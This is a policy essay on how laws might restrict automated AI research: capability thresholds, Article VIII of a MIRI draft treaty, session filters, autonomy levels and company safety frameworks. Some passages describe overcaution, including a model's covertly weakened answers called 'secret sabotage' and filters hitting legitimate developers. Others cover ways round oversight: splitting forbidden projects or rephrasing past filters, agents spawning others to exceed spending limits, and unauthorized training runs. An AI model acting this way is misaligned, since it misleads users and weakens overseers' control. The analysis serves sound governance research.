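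The third experiment tested judgement more directly. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

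Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers did badly, so these figures don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also won 20% of the time in that set, it would win most comparisons overall only if researchers chose badly at more than two thirds of all such moments. Using Claude to judge Claude's suggestions could also bias the results.

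The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. It suggests newer models are better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. That would help a researcher who asks for a second opinion, even if the model could not run the investigation alone. But Anthropic did not test whether models can choose a project, which is a larger decision than choosing the next step in one.

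### Why the remaining human work matters

A 52-fold gain on one step cannot make a whole project even twice as fast if that step takes up less than half of the time. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and it gives a simple formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Here f is the share of the original work that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, it takes 8 hours. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 28 hours and the speed-up is about 3.6. Deciding and interpreting now take more than two thirds of the time, up from a fifth. If agents also learn to do 15 of those 20 hours of work ten times as fast, leaving 5 hours for people, the project takes 14.5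 hours and the speed-up is about 6.9.

| Share of work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Speeding up agents without automating more of the work soon makes little difference. With 80% of the work automated, raising s from 10 to 52 increases the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.6. Keeping s at 10 but automating three quarters of the remaining human work increases it to 6.9. A modest improvement in research judgement could therefore speed up research more than a large improvement in coding, and a regulator who tracked only coding would miss the improvement in judgement.

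The formula assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size, but agents can add to it. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, so review became a new bottleneck. Agents can also reduce the need for judgement. A researcher who can run twenty experiments doesn't have to guess which one is best, though this uses more computing power. Part of the remaining time is spent on training runs rather than judgement, and a single run can take three months or more.

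Finding the right value of f for a real company is also difficult. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic on how much of its research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If agents did that 26% instantly and did nothing else, the speed-up could not exceed 1.35. But staff also use agents for much of the remaining work, so the true effect is probably larger. A rule based on the formula would have to specify how companies count work that people and agents do together.

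### Whether research judgement is a separate ability

Some evidence suggests that research judgement will lag behind coding for a long time. Developers use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but a choice of research direction has no such check. Its results may take months, and if they are poor, it may still be unclear whether the idea or the experiment was at fault. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, but cautions that work without easy checks may not have sped up in the same way. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, though it thinks a stall in progress is unlikely.

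If this view is right, a threshold based on research judgement would leave even the best coding agents on sale until a model could choose and carry out good research by itself.

Anthropic thinks research taste may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny, which earlier models could not do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some support. Models' time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning but grew at similar rates, so a weak start did not mean slow progress. Tesla's self-driving system was an exception, improving much more slowly. METR also relied largely on standard benchmarks, and there are hardly any good benchmarks for research judgement.

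Models can already judge some research well. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, models predict which ideas will work more accurately than human experts do. In the study with the $3,000 budgets, the AI reviewer rightly rejected both papers. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use their verdicts as the missing check and train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because both papers were bad and the reviewer might have rejected good ones too.

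The evidence slightly favors the view that judgement will improve with general training. Two measures have tracked judgement over time, METR's evaluation-design task and Anthropic's comparison of next steps, and newer models did better on both within a year. Both measures are narrow, and neither shows that a model can run a research program. But a legislator who expects models to keep lacking judgement would be assuming that progress will stop, which nobody has observed so far.

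A threshold based on judgement would also miss much of what worries people about automated research. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom from brilliant ideas, and that agents are already good at this work. If so, a company could speed up its research several times over with agents that have poor judgement, as long as people supplied the direction. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. Their results are evidence against full automation by the models they tested, but provide little evidence of how much those models could speed up a human team.

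Commercial customers also want judgement. Anthropic's example of a senior engineer's work is deciding what a team should build next quarter, and any software business would pay for help with that. If judgement comes from general training, the first model to pass a test of research judgement will probably also be the best available product for planning, analysis and design. A threshold based on research judgement would then still apply to commercial products, but later than one based on coding.

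A company might avoid this by weakening a model for one use and leaving its other abilities intact. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Buntz points out that such limits leave outside evaluators with fewer models to test. If the company gave its own researchers a version without the limits, a test of the public version would also be a poor guide to what they could do. A regulator applying a capability threshold would then need to test the internal version.

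## Drawing the line by task

Anthropic tried to recognize certain kinds of AI research in customers' requests to Claude Fable 5 and gave weaker help with those, rather than basing its limits on a test of what the model could do. A law could similarly list tasks that agents must not perform and leave all other tasks unrestricted. Businesses could then keep the best agents, but sellers, customers and inspectors would all have to be able to tell whether a task was on the list. They could do this for some specialized work, but for much of the everyday programming around AI models, they would need facts that the request does not contain.

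### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The most developed list is *Article VIII* of a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty is meant to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Other articles limit the size of training runs. Article VIII restricts research that would let developers get better models from the same computing power or make violations harder to detect. It has five classes of restricted research:

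1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
2. methods for training models across scattered machines or on consumer hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The article applies to research by both people and agents. A legislator who wanted to restrict only automated research could use the same list and forbid agents to do the research on it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a reason to cover agents in any case: restrictions focused on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate the research.

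Most of what coding agents do for AI companies would count as improving the methods used to create frontier models. *Article II* defines these methods as the broad set used in AI development, including model architectures, data curation and ways of dividing training among many chips. The definition includes post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training, but excludes prompting because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Article II* does not separately define a frontier model, so the word "frontier" does little to narrow the category.

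A Research Controls division, part of the treaty's new international agency, would classify all restricted research as controlled or banned. Countries would have to prevent banned research, monitor controlled research, and make the controlled research available for the division to review. The division would answer questions from researchers and companies about the boundaries and could change them. Article VIII does not assign any of the five classes to either category, so a company could not tell from the text alone whether it had to report a project or abandon it.

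Under *Article IX*, each country would have an agency to explain the categories to researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations and collect reports of inadvertent discoveries. The drafters evidently expect some people to do restricted research by accident. Countries also must not assist banned research, for example by providing controlled tools, so they would have to decide whether this prohibition covers selling a coding agent to someone who uses it for such research.

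MIRI researchers also wrote a narrower version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification. A new training method is restricted only if it promises a significant gain in capabilities or a dramatic saving in computing power. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid almost all collateral damage outside AI, but accept that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within the field.

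They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that limits on computing power would not last without such restrictions. By the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could get the same result with one twenty-seventh of the computing.

The drafters admit that they do not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. A later paper by one of them, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), describes 28 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research to restrict. *The Closing Window* also leaves the exact scope open. Anyone who wants to turn Article VIII into law would therefore have to write most of the definitions.

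### Defining a ban by its outcome

Both versions define their most important class of research partly by its effects, so someone has to predict before a project starts whether it would improve AI models and, under the narrower version, whether the improvement would be significant. Scher acknowledges that this is inherently difficult.

A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, criticizes a more extreme form of this approach. Some proposals would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, and define it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The essay argues that a rule defined only by the final harm cannot take effect until the harm has happened. It recommends that legislators instead ban specific, measurable precursors and impose strict liability, which makes violators liable without proof of intent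 or carelessness. It bases this recommendation on thresholds from nuclear arms control, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles able to carry 500 kg over 300 km.

The draft treaty partly follows this advice. Article II defines ASI by an outcome, the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so nobody has to wait for the outcome or prove intent. Those limits are numbers an inspector can check, and Article VIII has no equivalent because research can't be measured in units the way plutonium can be measured in kilograms.

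*What could a policy banning AGI look like*, however, questions whether a vague definition is much of a problem, since the law often uses vague terms. The lawyer's essay replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but perhaps not a mistake about AGI. It also warns that companies would work right up to a vague boundary and treat fines as a business expense, as some do with tax law.

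The first part of this reply has less force against a restriction on automated research, because one wrongly permitted bug fix would not be a catastrophe and a regulator could correct its guidance as cases came in. But a vague restriction would hurt commercial users, especially if combined with strict liability. A seller liable for every forbidden task its agent performed, whatever precautions the seller took, would have good reason to block anything that resembled one. Strict liability therefore suits a short, exact list much better than it suits Article VIII.

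Another approach is to prohibit improvements of any size. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for reducing extinction risk from AI, includes the rule "No AIs improving other AIs". The rule covers only systems found by mathematical optimization, not code written by people. It therefore exempts ordinary software but not coding agents, whose models are produced by such optimization. One critic thought the rule would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful.

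### Eight requests to a coding agent

The table applies the wording of both versions to eight requests that a business or a researcher might make.

| Request | Version published with the book | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions for a shop's chatbot | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tune a model for a hospital by a standard method | Allowed | Allowed |
| Develop a way to train large models across thousands of home computers | Restricted | Restricted |
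| Search for a better training recipe for general models | Restricted | Restricted if the gain is significant |
| Fix a bug in a data pipeline | Depends on where the data goes | Depends on where the data goes and how much the fix helps |
| Speed up a chip routine for serving a model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Repair an open-source training library | Unclear | Probably allowed, unless the gain is large |
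| Write a capability test | Unclear | Unclear |

The chatbot is the easiest case, because new instructions leave the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning the hospital's model does change them, since it means training the model further on specialized data. But Article VIII restricts improvements to training methods, and the hospital is using an existing method. The narrower version also lists medical diagnosis as a permitted application.

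The answer could change if the hospital asked the agent to find a better fine-tuning method, because a method that teaches a model radiology efficiently might also teach it law or programming. Readers of the draft have suggested banning any system that works well when copied into another domain. This test would separate a medical dataset from a general training method, but someone would have to try the method in other domains to apply it.

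Both versions clearly restrict training large models across home computers, because they name this type of method. The version published with the book also clearly restricts the search for a better recipe, which commercial models can already do. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark that gives an AI system an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and measures how much the system can improve it in ten hours on one chip. The score rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 41.8% for Claude Fable 5 by August 2026, compared with a human baseline of 51.1%. A ban on this task would therefore remove something that customers can now buy. Under the narrower version, nobody would know whether the ban applied until the search had produced a result and someone had measured the gain.

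A data pipeline is a program that collects, cleans and delivers data. Suppose it wrongly deletes every record containing an accented letter. The repair is the same few lines of code whether the records are a retailer's orders or the text for a frontier model's next training run. Only the repair for the training text could fall under Article VIII, as "data curation". Even then, someone might argue that fixing a bug restores a method rather than improving it.

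The draft is inconsistent about the faster chip routine. Article VIII mentions the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use", which seems to include serving a model to customers. But Article II excludes methods that leave the parameters unchanged, and a faster serving routine leaves them unchanged. The notes to the narrower version, however, list advances in inference algorithms among those a ban would need to cover.

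Someone who fixes an open-source training library usually cannot know who will use the fix. If it stops crashes when training runs on more than a hundred chips, it may help both a university laboratory and a frontier company. It might count as an improvement to a method for dividing training among chips, even if the person who wrote it meant only to help the university.

Capability tests do not change the model being tested, and Article II does not list them among its methods. Chan and colleagues, however, count both evaluation and safety research as AI research. Developers can also train models on tests that have automatic graders. Banning capability tests would obstruct the people who measure whether models are dangerous, but exempting them would leave open a way to produce training tasks.

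The difficult cases depend on where the data goes, who will use the repair, or what someone later does with a test. An agent could ask the user, but it usually could not check the answer. The Research Controls division could keep all the difficult cases legal by putting them in the controlled category, but people who maintain data pipelines and open-source libraries would then have to accept monitoring of work that now requires no permission.

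### Ordinary work, shared gains and split projects

A task list can restrict machine-learning work unrelated to frontier development. According to Clark, the AI startup Intology used its research agent, Locus, to design and train a language model for Bubble, a company whose customers build apps without writing code. Bubble now uses the model in its product, with about 2.8 times lower error and 105 times lower cost. This was automated AI research by almost any definition. The narrower version would probably allow it as research on a specific application, but a ban on automated searches for better models would not.

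The same list can miss work that does advance the frontier. Intology also raised Claude Opus 5's PostTrainBench score from 34.1% to 44.7% by running the model inside Locus. This produced a better automated researcher without changing the model's parameters, so Article II's exclusion would seem to apply. Every company that sells coding agents routinely improves the program around the model, so a regulator who closed this gap would directly restrict the commercial product.

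General efficiency gains raise a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores, so the training computers spend much of their time producing the model's output. A routine that makes it cheaper to produce output for customers can therefore make training cheaper too. Companies can keep using such routines to cut training costs if the list omits them, but including them would restrict work that every seller of AI services does to reduce its bills.

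A company can also divide a forbidden project into parts that look innocent. Suppose a team wants to know whether training on easy examples before hard ones produces a better model. It asks an agent to write a program that sorts files by a number in a spreadsheet. In a separate session, it asks for a script that runs the same job with two settings files. In another, it pastes in two columns of numbers and asks which falls faster. The team never mentions AI in these requests, and it combines the answers itself. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because programmers routinely break large jobs into small ones.

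The narrower version addresses one way of splitting the work, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. This version makes each country responsible for its own part. That does not help an inspector who sees only one part and cannot tell what it belongs to.

Scher suggests having AI systems review the code, experiment logs and research documents of high-risk organizations. An AI reviewer with all of this material could easily recognize the team's experiment. It could also report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher notes that inspectors would have to be sure that the system reviewed the right code every time and that nobody could trick it. They would also have to know which organizations to examine, so the rule would no longer depend on tasks alone.

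### Screening ten million sessions

For commercial agents, the most direct way to enforce a task list is to screen what users ask for and what the agents do. Scher says many AI companies already use automated classifiers to detect other prohibited uses, and expects that adding AI research to them would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder.

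When forbidden work is rare, even a filter with a low error rate can produce a large share of wrong flags. In a hypothetical example, a seller's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 1%, or 100,000, are forbidden AI research. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions would find 95,000 forbidden sessions and miss 5,000. It would also flag 99,000 of the 9.9 million permitted sessions, so about half of its 194,000 flags would be wrong.

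The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is

correct share = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of sessions that are forbidden research, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Hypothetical case | Research caught | Research missed | Ordinary sessions flagged | Flags that are wrong |
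|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95,000 | 5,000 | 99,000 | 51% |
| Filter wrongly flags only 0.1% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| Only 0.1% of sessions are research | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 91% |
| A second check, equally accurate and independent, reviews every flag | 90,250 | 9,750 | 990 | 1% |

If a person spent five minutes on each flag in the original example, the seller would need about 2,000 full-time reviewers. A second automated check looks much cheaper, but the last row holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier mislabels a data-pipeline repair, the other probably would too.

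If a research project takes three sessions, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping the filter, all three will escape only about once in 8,000 projects. An inspector who needs to catch only one session per project can tolerate some misses. But an ordinary programmer who runs 200 sessions a year has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. The 1-in-8,000 figure also assumes that each session is recognizable as research. The team that divided its experiment into sorting, running and comparing could escape every time, as could users who disguised their work.

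According to Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 gave three examples of the work its filter targeted: building systems for the initial training of models, building infrastructure for distributed training, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that the filter affected about 0.03% of usage, according to Wirebyte's *Anthropic apologizes for undisclosed Claude Fable 5 AI research restrictions*.

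That share of the hypothetical 10 million sessions would be 3,000 a day. Even if every flag were wrong, there would be far fewer false flags than the 99,000 in the example. But if 100,000 sessions were AI research, the filter would miss at least 97,000 of them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's stated target was frontier development of language models, not all AI research and development. A seller can keep false flags rare by choosing a narrow target, but most AI research will then get through the filter.

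The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that restrictions on other kinds of programming have also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting.

### Narrow lists and licenses

The best argument for drawing the line by task is that some tasks are easy to name and few businesses need them done. A shop or a bank seldom has to design an AI chip or develop a way to train large models across home computers. A legislator could ban agents from such work without much harm to ordinary customers and, because the list is so short, could reasonably impose strict liability for violations.

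But a narrow list would leave out much of the work in which agents already speed up AI research, such as monitoring training runs and diagnosing crashes.

Users also need to know when a filter has stopped them. Anthropic at first weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. A hospital engineer who sees a refusal can appeal it or use another tool, but one who receives a deliberately poor answer may put it into service. Visible refusals also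 help people trying to evade the filter, who can rephrase a request until it passes.

The filter applied to Anthropic's customers but not to its own researchers. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who objected that this would let the company with the best model keep advancing the frontier while hindering everyone else. A law could apply the same list to internal deployment, but inspectors would then need access to the company's own sessions as well as its customers'.

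Licensing could help with work that a list cannot classify clearly. Under one of Scher's proposals, high-risk organizations and researchers would register their research plans before starting, and software could do much of the review. American institutions already review studies on human subjects in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for clinical trials, though Scher thinks automated review could be much faster. Registration would also make the law easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily establish whether a company registered a project than whether the project would have advanced the frontier.

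A seller could exempt licensed users from the filter for the work they had registered. If license holders hypothetically accounted for 90% of the 99,000 false flags in the screening example, only 9,900 would remain. The exemption would have to be specific, because a hospital's license to fine-tune medical models should not cover a search for better general training methods.

The number of licenses would depend on how much the list covered. Scher's estimates of how many people are relevant to frontier AI development range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and AI chip company employees. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. A regulator could plausibly license that many people. If the list also covered routine work on data pipelines, serving code and training libraries, the number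 would move toward the tens of millions, and many of the applicants would be the business users the rule was supposed to leave alone.

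## Drawing the line by autonomy

Many of the hard cases on a task list, such as the data-pipeline repair and the faster chip routine, are jobs that a person gives to an agent and then checks. A law could permit all such assisted work, whatever its purpose, and forbid agents only from doing AI research and developing new AI systems without anyone directing them. Businesses and researchers could then keep using their coding agents.

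A ban on unsupervised research would change little at first. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a British government publication, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The ban would mainly stop companies from removing the people who remain.

### The human-approval red line

In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line for AI development that would bar AI systems from improving themselves or other AI systems unless people explicitly approved the work and took part in it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the proposal in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and pointed out that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful approval.

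Suppose an agent spends a week testing a new training recipe. It runs 5,000 commands and 60 small experiments, requests one large training run, and produces one model. A person could approve every command, every experiment, only the large run, or only the release of the finished model. They could also approve the whole project at the start and return when it is finished. Each counts as explicit human approval, but the number of decisions ranges from 5,000 to one. Assistance requires more than approval, because a person has to take part in the work, but the red line does not specify how much.

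Clymer and colleagues set two thresholds instead of trying to define approval, and proposed safeguards that companies should have in place before their agents reach either one. Agents reach the first when giving them up would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. They reach the second, higher threshold when they can quickly improve AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They must be able to do this with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

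Before reaching the first threshold, companies should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. Before reaching the second, they should promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks and secure their software against theft, including by the agents themselves. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action.

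Clymer and colleagues' first threshold measures how much a company depends on its agents, so a company could cross it even if its staff approved every experiment. Their safeguards call for developers to understand how their models came about, and not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This suggests that, rather than just checking for a signature, an inspector could ask the person who approved a training run to explain what it was for and what evidence supported it.

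### One project at six levels

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use the scale that Epoch AI applied to research tasks, with its grades labeled AL0 to AL5. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. By "handoff" they mean gradually delegating research, review and decisions to agents until no person is involved. The table applies the scale to an imagined project that tests whether a new training recipe also works on a larger model.

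| Autonomy level | How the project runs |
|---|---|
| AL0 | A researcher designs, codes, runs and interprets every experiment without AI. |
| AL1 | The researcher does the work and occasionally asks a model to explain an error. |
| AL2 | An agent drafts scripts and charts. The researcher directs each step and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | The agent codes and runs whole experiments. The researcher closely directs the work, chooses among the options and puts the results together. |
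| AL4 | The researcher asks whether the recipe works at larger scale. The agent plans the experiments, runs them and writes up the answer, while the researcher corrects its course and approves the result. |
| AL5 | The agent chooses the recipe, tests it and adopts it for the next model, with little or no human involvement. |

A legislator could start the ban at any of these levels. According to Anthropic's figures, a ban starting at AL3 would have covered more than 90% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, and one starting at AL4 would have covered 26%. A ban starting at AL5 would have covered none of the work Anthropic measured, because the company reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

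The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also hard to apply. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as people directed. The work is at AL3 if those directions specify each experiment and at AL4 if they give only a goal and a deadline, but the same researcher might give both kinds of direction in one afternoon.

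AL4 is also an ordinary way to use a commercial coding agent. A shop owner who asks for a working export button, lets the agent find and fix the fault, and then approves the change has delegated as much as the researcher at AL4. A ban on AL4 therefore has to be limited to AI research, or it would remove a main selling point of the commercial product. But then the regulator needs a definition of AI research, which brings back all the problems with task lists. The autonomy rule still has the advantage that supervised work within AL3 would be legal even if nobody could decide whether it was AI research.

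Company-wide percentages can also hide the case that such a rule is meant to catch. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. If agents lead two or three tasks in every project, people would be closely involved in each one. But if agents lead all ten tasks in two projects and six tasks elsewhere, those two projects could run from idea to result with people only approving the output. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level of each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which agents lead everything. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that the state require similar reporting.

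The levels could also trigger different duties instead of a single ban. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a column on a Chinese business website whose title means "When AI starts building itself", proposes five grades of its own:

1. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra restrictions.
2. Systems that automatically optimize for a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that propose hypotheses or change a model's structure must have limited resources and pass outside tests.
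4. Systems that do most of the research need a license and continuous audits.
5. Unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement is forbidden in principle.

The column would also prevent any one system from doing all of the following: proposing a change, making it and judging the result. Every major change would require human approval. Most commercial use would fall in the first grade, but some could fall in the second. For example, a business that asks an agent to keep speeding up its website until the pages load in one second has set a fixed goal for automatic optimization. The rule would therefore have to exempt software unrelated to AI development.

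### What an agent may do and spend without approval

An agent's autonomy level doesn't measure how much damage it could do. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the resources and permissions an agent can use without asking anyone. These include the computing power it can assign to experiments and its access to training runs and to the tests companies use to evaluate models. They compare an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models. Both might work alone for days, but only the researcher could affect how the company trains and tests its next model.

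A rule could consider both an agent's autonomy and its computing power. It might allow a highly autonomous agent to use a laptop's worth of computing power but not to use a training cluster freely. Most businesses would be unaffected, since few let an agent train large models. Such a rule would limit what particular agents can do without permission, whereas a cap on a company's total computing power would also apply to experiments that people had approved.

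The limit has to apply to groups of agents. If each agent may spend $1,000 without approval, one agent that starts 200 others can spend about $200,000 without breaking the rule. Pistillo and colleagues therefore count the permissions of groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as those of single agents.

They also suggest that companies list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving an expensive training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a new model, weakening oversight of agents, or choosing which version of a model to develop further. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not specified which ones.

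Such a list is probably the most practical way for a legislator to draw the line by autonomy. Banks and shops rarely decide whether to start an expensive training run, so they could keep their coding agents as autonomous as they liked. An inspector would also have far fewer events to examine than if every command needed approval. But the list would leave the work between the listed decisions unrestricted, including most of the coding and experiments that already speed up research.

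The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, is working on the same distinction. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2026), Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The configuration matters because the same model can be harmless in one arrangement and worrying in another, depending on what it may change and who checks it. But the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page reports "no consensus" on how to oversee such systems, so legislators cannot yet adopt an agreed standard.

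Any such standard would also have to cover improvements to the software around an unchanged model, which the draft treaty misses, as Intology's Locus showed. The forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things* lists these improvements as the kind of recursive self-improvement already visible with coding agents.

### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier companies' policies set thresholds for automated research, but these mostly concern how fast research progresses, not whether people are involved. In August, Anthropic assessed whether its research speed had doubled. In a November filing for its stock market listing, the company said it might soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

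The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this would be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

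The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Clymer and colleagues quote the company describing the risk as "misuse" of models that can speed up AI progress.

A company could cross any of the speed thresholds while people still approved every experiment. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for arguing that risk was very low without considering that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the models in question posed very low risk, partly because its own tests had shown that they could not do the research by themselves.

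The same criticism applies to a legal ban that starts at full autonomy. Such a ban would address the worry that people will lose understanding and control of AI research, but would do little to keep research from becoming too fast for companies and governments to respond. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before while people still directed the company's research.

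Anthropic's August report shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed a threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on August 14, and it covered the period to July 15. METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold appeared only on November 5. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the speedup than "less than two".

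The July models were sixteen weeks old by the time METR published this view. METR's estimate of time horizon growth implies that the length of task the best models can complete roughly doubles in that time. A law that depended on such reviews would need to set a deadline for them and specify what happens while the result is uncertain. For example, it could require the extra safeguards whenever an independent reviewer finds it plausible that a company has crossed the threshold.

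The companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Companies may have good reasons for this, since early definitions often turn out to be unclear. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. A legal threshold would prevent companies from changing or ignoring it, but they would then have less reason to act voluntarily on dangerous models that fall below it.

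### Rules in open-source projects

Many open-source software projects already permit AI assistance but require a person to stay involved. Their code is public, and anyone can propose a change, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for such projects, along with 36 well-known projects and organizations, and found 281 policies on AI contributions.

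| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Hora and colleagues also counted 26 bans on fully autonomous agents. The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label contributions that seem to come from an agent alone and close them after three days unless a person responds. But far more projects require contributors to understand the work they submit than ban autonomous agents. The maintainers of Rust Analyzer, a programming tool, ask for "a human in the loop who understands the work". Under rules like this, an agent may write all the code if the contributor has reviewed and tested it and can answer questions about it.

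These projects show that people can state the autonomy line in a few sentences and apply it to everyday programming. However, Hora and colleagues studied what the policies contained, not how often contributors obeyed them. The rules are also very new. Of the 92 separate AI policy files the researchers tracked, 8 dated from 2025 and the rest from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them.

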